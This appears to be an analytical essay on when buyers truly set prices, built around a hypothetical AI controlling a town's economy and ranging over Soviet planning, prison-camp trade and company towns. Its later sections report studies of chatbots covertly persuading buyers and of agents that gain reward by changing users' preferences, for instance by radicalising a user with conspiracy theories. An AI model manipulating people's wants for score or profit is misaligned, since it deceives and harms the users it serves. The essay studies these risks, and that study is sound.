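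Suppose a state bakery's first loaf costs 1 to make, the second costs 2, and so on. The ten buyers start with their original values, from 10 down to 1, and those values later double.

| Buyers' values | Board's price | Loaves baked | Loaves wanted | Board's next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 down to 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Raise the price |
| 10 down to 1 | 5.50 | 5 | 5 | Keep it |
| 20 down to 2 | 5.50 | 5 | 8 | Raise the price |
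| 20 down to 2 | 9 | 9 | 6 | Lower the price |
| 20 down to 2 | 7.50 | 7 | 7 | Keep it |

The board writes every number in the second column, but the buyers determine which number it can stop at. When they want bread more, the price rises by 2 and the bakery makes two more loaves. So these buyers set the price, just as the buyers did when an official watched the queue every evening. A price announced by an authority is therefore not necessarily a ritual one.

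Mises scorned such schemes. In *Human Action* (1949), in a chapter reprinted as Econlib's *The Impossibility of Economic Calculation under Socialism*, he wrote that their proponents wanted "people to play market as children play war, railroad, or school". He objected that one owner would be on every side of any deal for flour, ovens or land for new bakeries. That is a different failure from having ritual participants, though the quotation sounds like an early description of them. He was willing to assume that a socialist state could hand out money and sell consumer goods to the highest bidders, in which case shoppers would set the price of bread.

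Mises argued that trial and error works only when there is an independent way to recognise success. A man looking for his wallet knows when he has found it. An entrepreneur knows from a profit that customers approve, but a planner without prices for machines and materials can't work out whether there has been a profit. Lange's defenders can answer that a shortage of ovens is as visible as a shortage of loaves, so the planning board can correct the price of ovens in the same way.

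That answer works better for running existing bakeries than for deciding which new ones to build. Mises thought that decision belonged to investors who stood to lose their own wealth. If the state instead lent its capital to whichever manager offered the highest interest rate, the capital would go to managers who made bold promises, because a manager with no property has nothing to lose by making them.

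Friedrich Hayek objected in 1940 that the board would be slow and clumsy because it could not revise millions of prices as often, or in as much detail, as buyers and sellers on the spot. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, reports that Lange promised to reply that autumn but took a quarter of a century to do so, in the essay "The Computer and the Market". By then Lange thought that an electronic computer could solve the equations. Mises had already dismissed computers as irrelevant because, in his view, the planner lacked the data, such as what people would want once the economy had finished adjusting. Faster computers weaken Hayek's objection about speed, but they do less to answer Mises unless they can also be used to find out what people want.

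In 1945 a publisher asked Lange for a new edition of his book, and he replied that it was too far from his present views to revise. Kowalik thinks the most likely explanation is that Lange had moved towards a mixed economy with a full market.

The objection that bears most directly on a controller is political. The blogger Langbert argues that real planning bureaucracies were too inflexible for trial and error, and the Politburo of 1927 illustrates a worse problem. It knew that certain goods were in short supply, and it cut their prices. Lange's board would have raised them. Soviet experience is therefore weak evidence about how Lange's rule would perform, since the leadership didn't follow it, but it is good evidence that an authority with the power to set prices may have other things in mind. (Lange himself described the Soviet system in 1943 as a kind of war economy, run for rapid industrialisation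 and military preparation.)

Hayek's objection and most of Mises's objections are about whether the board would use resources well. A clumsy board could waste a lot of flour while its customers still really set the prices. But the scheme gives those customers no power to make the board follow its rule.

### A steady ruble

After the Second World War, the Soviet government repeatedly cut consumer prices while many goods were still scarce. According to *Stalin's Doctrine of Price Reductions during the Second World War*, the leadership believed that lower prices would strengthen the ruble. On paper they did, because each ruble would buy more at the listed prices.

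People who had saved rubles had reason to be wary. In the 1947 currency reform, the state exchanged old notes for new at ten to one but left wages unchanged. Someone with 10,000 rubles at home was left with 1,000. Savings-bank deposits below 3,000 rubles kept their full value, and the state reduced larger ones by a third or a half. Nakamura describes the reform as a confiscation meant to remove excess money.

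In later decades the loss was more gradual and harder to measure. In 1970, a hundred rubles spent at a collective-farm market bought food that would have cost about 60 rubles in a state shop. By 1989, it bought about 34 rubles' worth at state prices. A hundred rubles still bought the full amount in state shops when they had food. An AI scored on its ruble balance would have registered none of this, and scoring it on purchasing power instead would have required knowing which price to use and how long the queue was.

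## Captive buyers who still trade

Soviet shoppers could take their spare rubles to a peasant market. Prisoners of war can't go anywhere, and other people decide how much food reaches them, yet Allied prisoners in wartime Germany set the price of almost everything they ate. Patients on a New York hospital ward were also confined and bought things, but they set no prices. Buyers' freedom is therefore separate from their ability to set prices. To distinguish the two, it helps to ask who fixed the supply of goods, the buyers' budgets, the values they put on the goods, and the prices.

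| Market | Supply of goods | Budgets | Values | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison camp | Captors and Red Cross | Captors, Red Cross and senders of private parcels | Prisoners | Prisoners, by trading |
| Hospital ward with tokens | Staff | Staff, who set the wages | Patients | Staff |
| Coal town | Company and rival shops | Company, limited by rival mines | Miners | Company, limited by rival mines and shops |
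| Classroom market | Experimenter | Experimenter | Experimenter | Students, by trading |
| Market of random programs | Experimenter | Experimenter | Experimenter | Programs, by random bids |

### Cigarettes in a prison camp

*The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes the trade its author saw as a prisoner in Italy and then in Germany. The prisoners' captors issued rations, and the Red Cross sent parcels of tinned milk, jam, butter, biscuits, corned beef, chocolate and sugar, along with cigarettes. Everybody received the same amounts at regular intervals, and only private parcels made some men richer than others. The men still had plenty of reasons to trade because their tastes differed. A non-smoker, for example, would swap cigarettes for a smoker's chocolate. The prisoners were soon quoting every price in cigarettes and posting their offers on notice boards.

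The prisoners' wants moved these prices. In hot weather the men wanted less cocoa and more soap. When they discovered that raisins and sugar would make a strong drink, the market for dried fruit changed permanently. New prisoners arrived hungry and pushed up food prices generally. The weather and the new recipe are nearly pure cases of the test, because wants changed while the deliveries did not. The prisoners set prices even though they had no influence on what the Red Cross packed.

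Prices were also very sensitive to deliveries, because the prisoners smoked the cigarettes they used as money. In the early days cigarettes and parcels arrived every Monday, so prices sank towards Sunday night as the cigarettes ran out, and jumped on Monday morning. In August 1944 deliveries of parcels and cigarettes both fell by half, and food became slightly cheaper because the men cut their smoking by less than half. Suppose, to simplify, that 1,000 cigarettes arrive, the men smoke 600, and they spend the other 400 on 100 tins of food, at 4 cigarettes a tin. If only 500 cigarettes and 50 tins arrive, and the men cut their smoking to 400, they have 100 cigarettes left to spend and the price drops to 2 cigarettes a tin.

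The same cut changed the relative prices of goods. German margarine and jam, which nobody had wanted while there was enough Canadian butter and marmalade, now had a price. Bread rose, while chocolate and sugar fell. A rumour alone could also move prices. One morning in March 1945, the prisoners heard that parcels were coming, and Radford sold a treacle ration for four cigarettes after failing to get three. By ten o'clock they knew the rumour was false, and nobody would give two.

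The prisoners' own leaders tried to fix prices. They published a recommended scale, based partly on market prices and partly on the medical officer's advice, and crossed out notices whose prices differed from it by more than 5%. Many prisoners supported the scale because they felt that everything had a just price. It worked while supplies were steady and the camp's restaurant, a large buyer, kept to it. After the August cuts, the leaders lowered the scale late and rarely changed the relative prices of foods. Men traded privately at other prices, and the leaders had to take down more and more notices until they eventually gave up. They could remove notices, but they didn't control the goods as the Soviet state did through its ownership of the shops.

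None of this made the prisoners well off. The camp banned trade in German rations after several heavy smokers had traded away so much food that they were malnourished. In early 1945 the Red Cross cigarettes ran out, and then the food parcels did too. Food was scarcer than ever, but smokers almost gave it away for a cigarette. Its low price still reflected what the men wanted, even though they were going hungry.

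### Tokens on a hospital ward

In a token economy, hospital staff pay patients in tokens for work or for looking after themselves, and the patients spend the tokens on goods and privileges. Psychologists developed the system as a treatment. In the early 1970s the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio, working with the psychologist Robin Winkler and others, saw that it also provided a complete record of what each person earned and bought, which economists rarely had. They studied long-term psychiatric patients at Central Islip in New York, partly because a similar experiment with ordinary households would have cost too much.

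In *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, Kagel and Battalio (1980) explain how researchers recorded patients' purchases at one set of prices, changed the prices, and later restored the original ones. They compared each patient only with themselves, so differences between patients could not distort the result. Purchases shifted when the prices changed and typically moved back when the old prices returned, though often not all the way, perhaps because patients had formed new habits.

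Such an experiment measures how buyers respond to prices. The test for price-setters is whether prices respond to buyers, and on the ward they didn't. If every patient had come to want sweets twice as much, the shop would have sold more sweets at the price the staff had set. At most, the patients could have influenced what the hospital ordered. A demand curve from the ward would look like any other, so you couldn't tell from it that the patients had no say in the price.

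The distribution of earnings also looked ordinary. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it. For earnings at Central Islip it was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on the calculation, compared with 0.40 for the pre-tax incomes of American households by one measure. The staff set every wage, but the patients differed in how well they could do the jobs and how much they wanted to work.

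People inside a token economy can sometimes change its prices by refusing to work. In Toronto, researchers studying the effects of cannabis housed volunteers in a small economy. In the main experiments, which lasted 98 days, the volunteers wove belts for 2.50 Canadian dollars each and paid for their meals and entertainment out of their earnings. In an earlier pilot study, participants went on strike halfway through and won higher wages. Presumably the researchers gave in because they couldn't study work without workers. The strikers' power came from their ability to withhold work and had little to do with what they wanted to buy.

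### Scrip and the company store

Coal company towns are the closest historical parallel to the AI's town. Around 1910, a coal miner in southern West Virginia might have worked for, rented from and bought groceries from the same company. According to Boyd's *The Company Town*, between 65% and 80% of miners in Southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns in the early 1920s. Leases usually allowed the company to evict a family at five days' notice, and some owners kept out pedlars and deliveries from other shops. Many companies also issued scrip for use at the company store.

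The companies had less power over store prices than this suggests. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, argues that competition for workers held prices down. Suppose a miner earns $20 a week and spends $12 of it at the store. If the store raises its prices by 5%, he would be 60 cents a week better off at a mine in the next valley that pays the same wage and has kept its old prices. His employer can cut its prices again, raise his pay by about 60 cents, or lose him. As long as miners can move and know the prices elsewhere, a company that charges more at its store has to make up the difference in wages.

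Miners did move between mines. From 1910 to 1923, between 16% and 37% of the recruits transported to the Stonega mines in Virginia left without doing any work, often for other mines. One non-union operator attracted workers in 1916 by cutting store prices "to the bone". Stonega's stores made a net profit of 10% to 15% of sales from 1910 to 1915, and about 6% from 1916 to 1929.

In 1922 the United States Coal Commission found that company stores in southern West Virginia charged 4.2% more than independent stores nearby, and those in Alabama charged 7% more. Prices in the New River district were about 9% higher than in the city of Charleston, but Fishback notes that freight costs explained about half of the difference for flour.

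Scrip was also less of a trap than the town's tokens. It was usually an advance on wages, and miners received the rest in cash. In West Virginia in 1908, saloons and independent shopkeepers bought scrip at 65% to 85% of its face value and spent it at the company store, until most companies banned the practice. Miners often sold scrip because they wanted cash for things the company didn't offer, so the discount doesn't show that company goods were overpriced by the same amount. It does show that miners valued a dollar of scrip less than a dollar they could spend anywhere, even where the store's prices were fair.

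Boyd is less reassured about competition. The Coal Commission had declined to compare living costs across the country, so Boyd built a food price index from its data. Food was up to 15% cheaper in districts where few miners lived in company towns, such as those in Illinois and Ohio, and real incomes in a district like Illinois were about 70% higher. Boyd infers that miners moved between mines within a district but not between districts. If so, competition could stop a company from charging more than its neighbours, but it could not bring prices or wages into line with those in Illinois. (The index covers only food, and food may have been cheaper in Illinois for other reasons, such as nearby farms.)

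The coal company set prices and wages but did not control the miners' alternatives. Its restraint depended on there being other mines the miners could reach. The trustees' AI would not face this limit if it owned every employer in the region.

### Prices from a stack of cards

Economists can't directly observe how much people want something. The economist Vernon Smith solved this problem in the laboratory by assigning the values himself, a method called induced values. Each buyer gets a card with a number on it, and the experimenter pays the buyer that many dollars for a token. A buyer with a 10 card who buys a token for $6 keeps $4. Sellers get cards with costs. If ten students held cards numbered from 10 down to 1 and five tokens were for sale, this would reproduce the loaf market, and the experimenter would know before trading began that the price should settle between $5 and $6.

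Smith (1962) had students trade in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. He reported that prices quickly approached the market-clearing level, or competitive equilibrium. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls a similar market at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989, with six buyers and six sellers, most of them business students. One seller's first unit cost $34 and the second $46, and nobody could see anyone else's numbers. In theory, the price should have been between $82 and $86, and trading soon settled in the low eighties.

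The experimenter had already determined the price by choosing the cards, and could have raised it by printing larger numbers, although none of the students who found that price could have calculated it. The good had no name and no use, so the students had nothing to like about it. As long as they wanted to earn money, a change in their tastes would not have moved the price. They were close to being ritual participants, even though they bargained freely and nobody had told them what to charge.

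### Traders that bid at random

Next, the students wrote programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common, but their prices also settled between $82 and $86. The students wanted to compete against their teacher as well, so Sunder and Dan Gode wrote a program with a one-line strategy. As a buyer, it bid a random amount between zero and the value on its card. As a seller, it asked for a random amount between its cost and $200. It had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise its profit.

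Twelve copies of this program also traded at prices near the predicted one. More surprisingly, they matched the human traders' efficiency of around 99%. Sunder and Gode suspected a fault and spent months looking for one, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result. Gode and Sunder (1993) concluded in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero Intelligence (ZI) Traders* that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its rules, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

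Efficiency here means the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. In the loaf market, the best outcome gives the five loaves to the people who value them at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, for a total of 40. If the person who values a loaf at 5 gets one instead of the person who values it at 6, the total is 39 and efficiency is still 97.5%. A lottery among all ten people would give an average total of 27.5, or about 69% efficiency. Random bidding does much better than a lottery because the bids depend on the values. A program that values a loaf at 10 bids more than 5 half the time, while one that values it at 1 never does.

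Mistakes also tend to be either rare or small. A buyer who values the good much less than a rival can seldom outbid them. A buyer who values it nearly as much can often do so, but little value is lost when that happens. Sunder and Gode studied a simple market with one worthwhile trade and any number of buyers and sellers who should not trade, and found that expected efficiency never fell below about 80%.

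The random traders even pass the test for price-setters, except that they are not people. If ten such programs bid for five loaves and all their values double, every bid doubles for the same random draws, and so does every price. The test detects a connection between values and prices, even when the values are numbers that somebody typed in. A market can then be 99% efficient without anyone enjoying the gains. A controller could run an orderly market without people by supplying the values itself, much as the makers of AI tests supply simulated customers.

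Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute both of Gode and Sunder's main claims. First, they show that the random programs' prices don't really converge. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people. They imagine a grain exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a wheat contract, the next $371 and a third $736, day after day. Few people would say that prices in such a market had converged, even if the average were right.

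Their other objection concerns the rule that no buyer may bid more than the good is worth to it, which Gode and Sunder treated as a budget imposed by the market. But a shopper who values a loaf at 6 may have 10 in her purse, and no shop would stop her from offering 8. To enforce the rule, the market's organisers would have to find out how much each buyer valued the good and take away any money above that amount. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule describes a sensible trader who refuses to make a loss. Without it, random traders did not reach efficient outcomes.

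The second objection seems right, and it narrows the result. Efficient trade needs bids that depend on buyers' values, and market rules alone can't create that link. In the earlier example where every buyer had exactly 4 to spend, a real budget removed part of it. But one line of code is enough to make a trader follow the no-loss rule. Steady prices require more than that, but they don't require a human. Gjerstad and Shachat also report on a program that uses past bids and trades to estimate how likely an offer is to succeed, then picks the most profitable one. The typical standard deviation of its prices was 1.74, almost the same as for people.

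### Demand without decisions

Sunder traces the idea of the random trader to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that demand curves would slope down even if shoppers chose at random. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof. A shopper has income I and spends a random fraction α of it on one good and the rest on another. If the first good costs p, the average quantity bought is

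x = āI / p,

where ā is the average of α. With an income of 12 and an average fraction of one half, the shopper buys 3 units on average at a price of 2, but only 2 units at a price of 3. Becker assumed that every affordable combination was equally likely. Peck shows that the result holds for any pattern of random choice, provided that ā lies strictly between 0 and 1.

By the same formula, if N such shoppers face a fixed supply X, they will buy all of it at a price of NāI / X. A hundred shoppers with an income of 12 each will buy all 200 units at a price of 3. If a controller doubled their incomes, the price would double to 6, even though the shoppers have no preferences.

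Becker's other imaginary shopper is inert and buys the same things as last time whenever possible. Suppose loaves and eggs cost 1 each and everyone has 12 to spend. The price of a loaf then rises to 2, and everyone's income rises to 18, which is just enough for 6 loaves and 6 eggs. Someone who used to buy 3 loaves and 9 eggs can still afford that, but someone who used to buy 10 loaves and 2 eggs can't, because 18 now buys at most 9 loaves. The heaviest bread buyers have to cut back and nobody has a reason to buy more, so average bread purchases fall.

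The economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker had explained how such shoppers react to a price but not where the price comes from. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, accept that Becker seems to have assumed an imaginary auctioneer who calls out prices. They think the example of the random traders answers Kirzner's objection, because a double auction produces prices without an auctioneer or planning by the traders. Given Gjerstad and Shachat's findings, this explains the average price better than it explains a stable one.

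Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) agrees if a rational market is one where demand slopes down, but cautions that such a market need not allocate goods efficiently. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer make the same point against the usual case for markets, in which every voluntary trade leaves both sides better off because each side chose what it preferred. That reasoning doesn't apply to a shopper who picks at random, yet the demand curve looks the same either way. They argue that a downward-sloping demand curve therefore can't rule out random choice, though they don't claim that real shoppers choose at random.

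Better evidence has to come from individuals. Peck points out that random shoppers' average purchases are exactly those of a rational consumer who always spends the same share of income on each good, so market totals would look the same for both. Watching one shopper over many weeks would reveal the difference, because a random shopper's basket would keep changing while prices and income stayed the same. The Central Islip records tracked individual patients in this way, and they showed that patients mostly went back to their old purchases when the old prices returned. That is good evidence that the patients had wants of their own, although those wants did not set prices on the ward.

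## Buyers whose wants are shaped by the seller

The patients at Central Islip had wants of their own but no influence on prices. In other markets, prices follow people's wants closely, but the seller partly shapes those wants. Suppose a bakery's campaign makes each of the ten buyers value a loaf at 3 more. With five loaves for sale, the price rises from between 5 and 6 to between 8 and 9. The buyers pass the test, but the bakery chose the change in their wants, so they may only be carrying out its decision.

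### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that a growing share of demand in rich countries was of this kind. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, he argued roughly as follows:

1. People's wants are urgent only if they are original with the people who have them.
2. As a society grows richer, the process of satisfying wants increasingly creates them.
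3. So the urgency of these wants is no reason to produce more.
4. So a society that produces more is not necessarily better off.

Wants spread partly by emulation, as when one family buys a new car and the neighbours then want one, and partly by advertising, on which about $110 billion was spent in 1987, according to a later edition of *The Affluent Society*. Galbraith thought that wants open to advertising can't be very urgent, since a hungry man doesn't need to be told that he needs food. He compared economists who take wants as given to a humanitarian who raises money for more hospital beds but refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

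Line 1 is stronger than Galbraith needed. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, and granted that it would be right to find him the shirts, even though those wants don't originate with him. Galbraith objected instead to wants created by the process of satisfying them, as if the man had bred the demons himself and every new shirt stirred them up.

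Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He accepted that people learn most of their wants from what others make and enjoy, and thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. By Galbraith's reasoning, he argued, literature would be nearly worthless, because nobody wanted it before it existed and schools still work to give children a taste for it.

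Hayek also objected that producers influence wants but do not determine them. A baker's advertisement competes with other bakers' advertisements and with the example set by neighbours, and each customer can still choose among all the offers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what people want.

Hayek seems right that a want's origin doesn't settle its importance. But that doesn't refute Galbraith's line 4, which claims only that if production creates wants as well as goods, people's eagerness to buy doesn't prove that they are better off than they would be with neither. How much power sellers have over wants is a question of fact, and the economist Milton Friedman later argued that Galbraith's hypotheses about the industrial system failed when tested against the evidence. Hayek's reply, however, assumes many uncoordinated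 producers, so it doesn't cover the controlled town, where the AI could run every advertisement.

### A finer test

Hayek's distinction suggests a finer test: would the price change if people's wants changed for reasons the seller did not choose? Suppose that after the bakery's campaign, a fashion for dieting lowers everyone's value for a loaf by 2. If the bakery does nothing, the price drops to between 6 and 7. If it advertises again and undoes a fraction k of the change, the price falls by only

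2 × (1 − k).

When k is one half, the price is between 7 and 8. When k is 1, it stays between 8 and 9, and the buyers only go through the motions. In these terms, Hayek claims that k is well below 1 for any single producer.

Buyers keep some influence even when a seller could undo every change in their tastes, if persuasion is expensive. If each change called for another campaign, the bakery would sometimes earn more by baking something else. This influence shrinks as persuasion gets cheaper.

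Buyers can pass the finer test as long as some influences on them are outside the seller's control. The students in Smith's laboratory fail it because the experimenter had written their values on cards. The test doesn't require wants that nobody has shaped, which may not exist. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form preferences partly by acting, using tools and even answering surveys. For example, people think better of a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate.

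### What willingness to pay leaves out

Buyers can pass the finer test and still be worse off for buying. They may be willing to pay because they are addicted or misinformed, or because everyone else has the product.

An addicted buyer may crave a product that she no longer much enjoys. Psychologists call this a gap between "wanting" and "liking". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this gap in conversations with AI. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some people got a version that sought a relationship with them and others got a colder one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by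 the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet these versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points keener on AI companionship in future. They had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the relationship-seeking versions produced one more such case per 23 people than the colder versions did. This is not clinical addiction, and participants did not pay for the conversations. But attachment peaked at a moderate setting, only somewhat warmer than the median model released in 2025. A company that tuned a chatbot to keep customers coming back could reach that setting without intending harm.

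Misinformation is a simpler way to raise demand. If a baker's false claim that bread prevents colds makes everyone willing to pay 4 more for a loaf, the price rises by 4 for a benefit that doesn't exist.

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) models sellers who choose both a price and how ethically to behave, including doctors who overprescribe addictive opioids and firms that overstate quality to gullible buyers. Suppose an additive makes people willing to pay 2 more for a loaf but does 5 worth of harm. A seller who gives social welfare a weight of α relative to profit compares the extra 2 with 5α, and so leaves the additive out only if α is above 0.4.

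That condition doesn't depend on the number of rivals. More rivals make it more tempting to win customers with the additive, but they also push prices down, which makes each customer worth less. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when prices are flexible, the two effects cancel exactly. If a regulator fixes the price, more competition makes sellers of such products behave worse. An AI scored only on money has an α of zero, so it would use the additive with or without rivals.

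### Products that people wish did not exist

People also buy things because going without is worse when everyone else has them. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured this for TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much money each student would want for deactivating an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked the same question again, but told students to assume that the other participants at their university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much each student would pay, or want to be paid, for all the participants to deactivate together. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied that they would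 accept it.

| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted when others have had an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure (the first row), TikTok is worth $55 to its average user. Yet the same users would pay $24 on average for all of them to be off it. The $79 difference roughly measures how bad it is to be without TikTok while others still have it. People who didn't use the platforms suffered from them too. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports that 83% of TikTok's non-users and 56% of Instagram's would pay something for a general deactivation. Users who stayed on a platform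 they wished didn't exist most often gave fear of missing out as the reason (40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram).

A general dislike of technology doesn't seem to explain these answers. Only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without map apps, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. Self-selection is a more serious worry, since only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students also put the chance that the general Instagram deactivation would happen at only about 45%. But those who thought it likelier valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt probably made the results less negative.

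Other products may work the same way. In hypothetical questions from a 2023 draft of the study, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without those brands. In the same draft, 91% of iPhone owners wanted a new model every other year instead of every year.

These users could pass the finer test, because TikTok would lose viewers if students lost interest in short videos for reasons of their own. A seller can also profit from a trap without making its product more enjoyable, by making it worse to go without. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which show iPhone users that the other person doesn't have an iPhone.

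### How far AI can move a buyer

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so about 20% of choices would fall on sponsored books by chance. The last column shows how well people could identify the sponsored books afterwards, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

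| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

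With the persuasive chatbot, people were about six times as likely to choose a sponsored book as an unsponsored one. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly best predicted success, so much of the persuasion may have worked by making those books look worse.

Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups, and the researchers infer that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That seems too strong, because the books cost $7.40 on average and most people in every group preferred the dollar, so few can have wanted their book very much. The chatbots shifted demand from one book to another, but there is no sign that they increased it. When participants learned which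 books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by about 1 point in the search group.

Results from Google DeepMind are more mixed. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, while others read cards slanted the same way. In the finance studies, people who talked to the model were more likely to change their view of two funds and to stake bonus money on their choice. In the health studies, the model changed some people's views about food supplements but did not significantly affect whether they gave up part of their bonus for a trial. When the model had a goal but no instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening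 people's existing preferences for a supplement. Results in India mostly differed from the other two countries.

On this evidence, AI can easily steer people between similar, cheap products in a single session. It is less certain whether AI can create strong and lasting wants. Kirk and colleagues' trial lasted longer and found a growing attachment, but to the AI itself rather than to goods it was selling.

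### Agents that gain by changing people

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually shifts its users' wants in commercially valuable directions while appearing to serve them. An AI might do this without being told to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose actions can change how a person will judge what the agents do later.

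In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first showing scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. Over H showings the total is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2).

If the agent's score depends on Bob's reactions at the time, the best plan for any period longer than two steps is to show him conspiracy theories every time. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change once and cannot change back. If the agent could earn a higher average score from the changed person than from the unchanged one, its best plan over a long enough period is to change the person.

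Shortening the period doesn't reliably help, because an agent that looks only one step ahead has reason to serve clickbait and ignore the loss of trust that follows. Judging plans by Bob's original wants protects him in this case, but it would also stop someone from outgrowing a bad habit. Another rule allows only plans that every possible version of Bob would prefer to having no AI at all, which here leaves the AI with nothing to do. The paper compares eight such objectives and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

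A sales figure resembles the score in Bob's example, because buyers pay according to what they want at the time. Suppose the trustees' AI owns the bakery and can raise the value of a loaf to customers by 3 in either of two ways. Better ingredients would cost 1 a loaf, or 5 a day. A campaign that permanently changed people's tastes would cost 60 once. Either would bring in 15 more a day, but the campaign would be cheaper after twelve days. In Thompson's model, an AI leaves people enough to live on because it is patient. Here, patience makes the AI more willing to pay to change people's tastes, although a patient seller would also avoid tricks that drive customers away.

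Line 4 of the self-limitation argument, that people's demand counts only if they fare well, is therefore false as it stands. It drew on the idea that frightened people make poor customers, but fear of missing out kept many students on Instagram. An AI that had to sell to people would still need them to be alive, have money and respond to its offers. It would choose between giving them what they wanted and changing what they wanted according to which cost less.

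## Buyers that are not human

An AI that wants money needs customers, but they don't have to be people. Companies already buy many things from other companies. Economists usually assume that these purchases serve people in the end, as when a carmaker buys engines because drivers want cars. If such purchases could continue without serving people, an AI could grow rich by selling to machines. Line 2 of the self-limitation argument, that money has worth only because people want what it buys, would then be false even if no controller had fixed a price.

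### A steel firm and a robot firm

Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* imagines such an economy. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to help humanity, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the chain a mother wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software and robots because each change raises profits. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Finally the customers change too, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, in an economy that would still show every sign of growth.

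Alexander's simplest version has only two firms. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other firm's product if that is cheap enough. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and digs up enough ore for 12 tonnes before it wears out. The two firms would then have 20% more steel after each round and could keep growing until the ore ran out, whether or not any person wanted steel or robots.

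Alexander doubts that this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. Later companies sold to those companies, and so on, so every firm should serve people directly or indirectly unless a loop forms by accident. People should also remain the ultimate shareholders, since they provided the money for the first funds.

He is less sure about gradual drift. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a shopper, and each slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the errors could add up. If each company passed on 99% of what the shopper wanted, about 37% would reach the mine. Alexander also mentions a real accident, in which two pricing programs reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. Presumably nobody bought the book at that price, so the loop produced no income, and a loop needs buyers who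 can pay if it is to last.

People might also create such buyers deliberately. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. The charity would affect the economy in proportion to its money, like the machines in the earlier example of food and computing.

### Where the price of ore comes from

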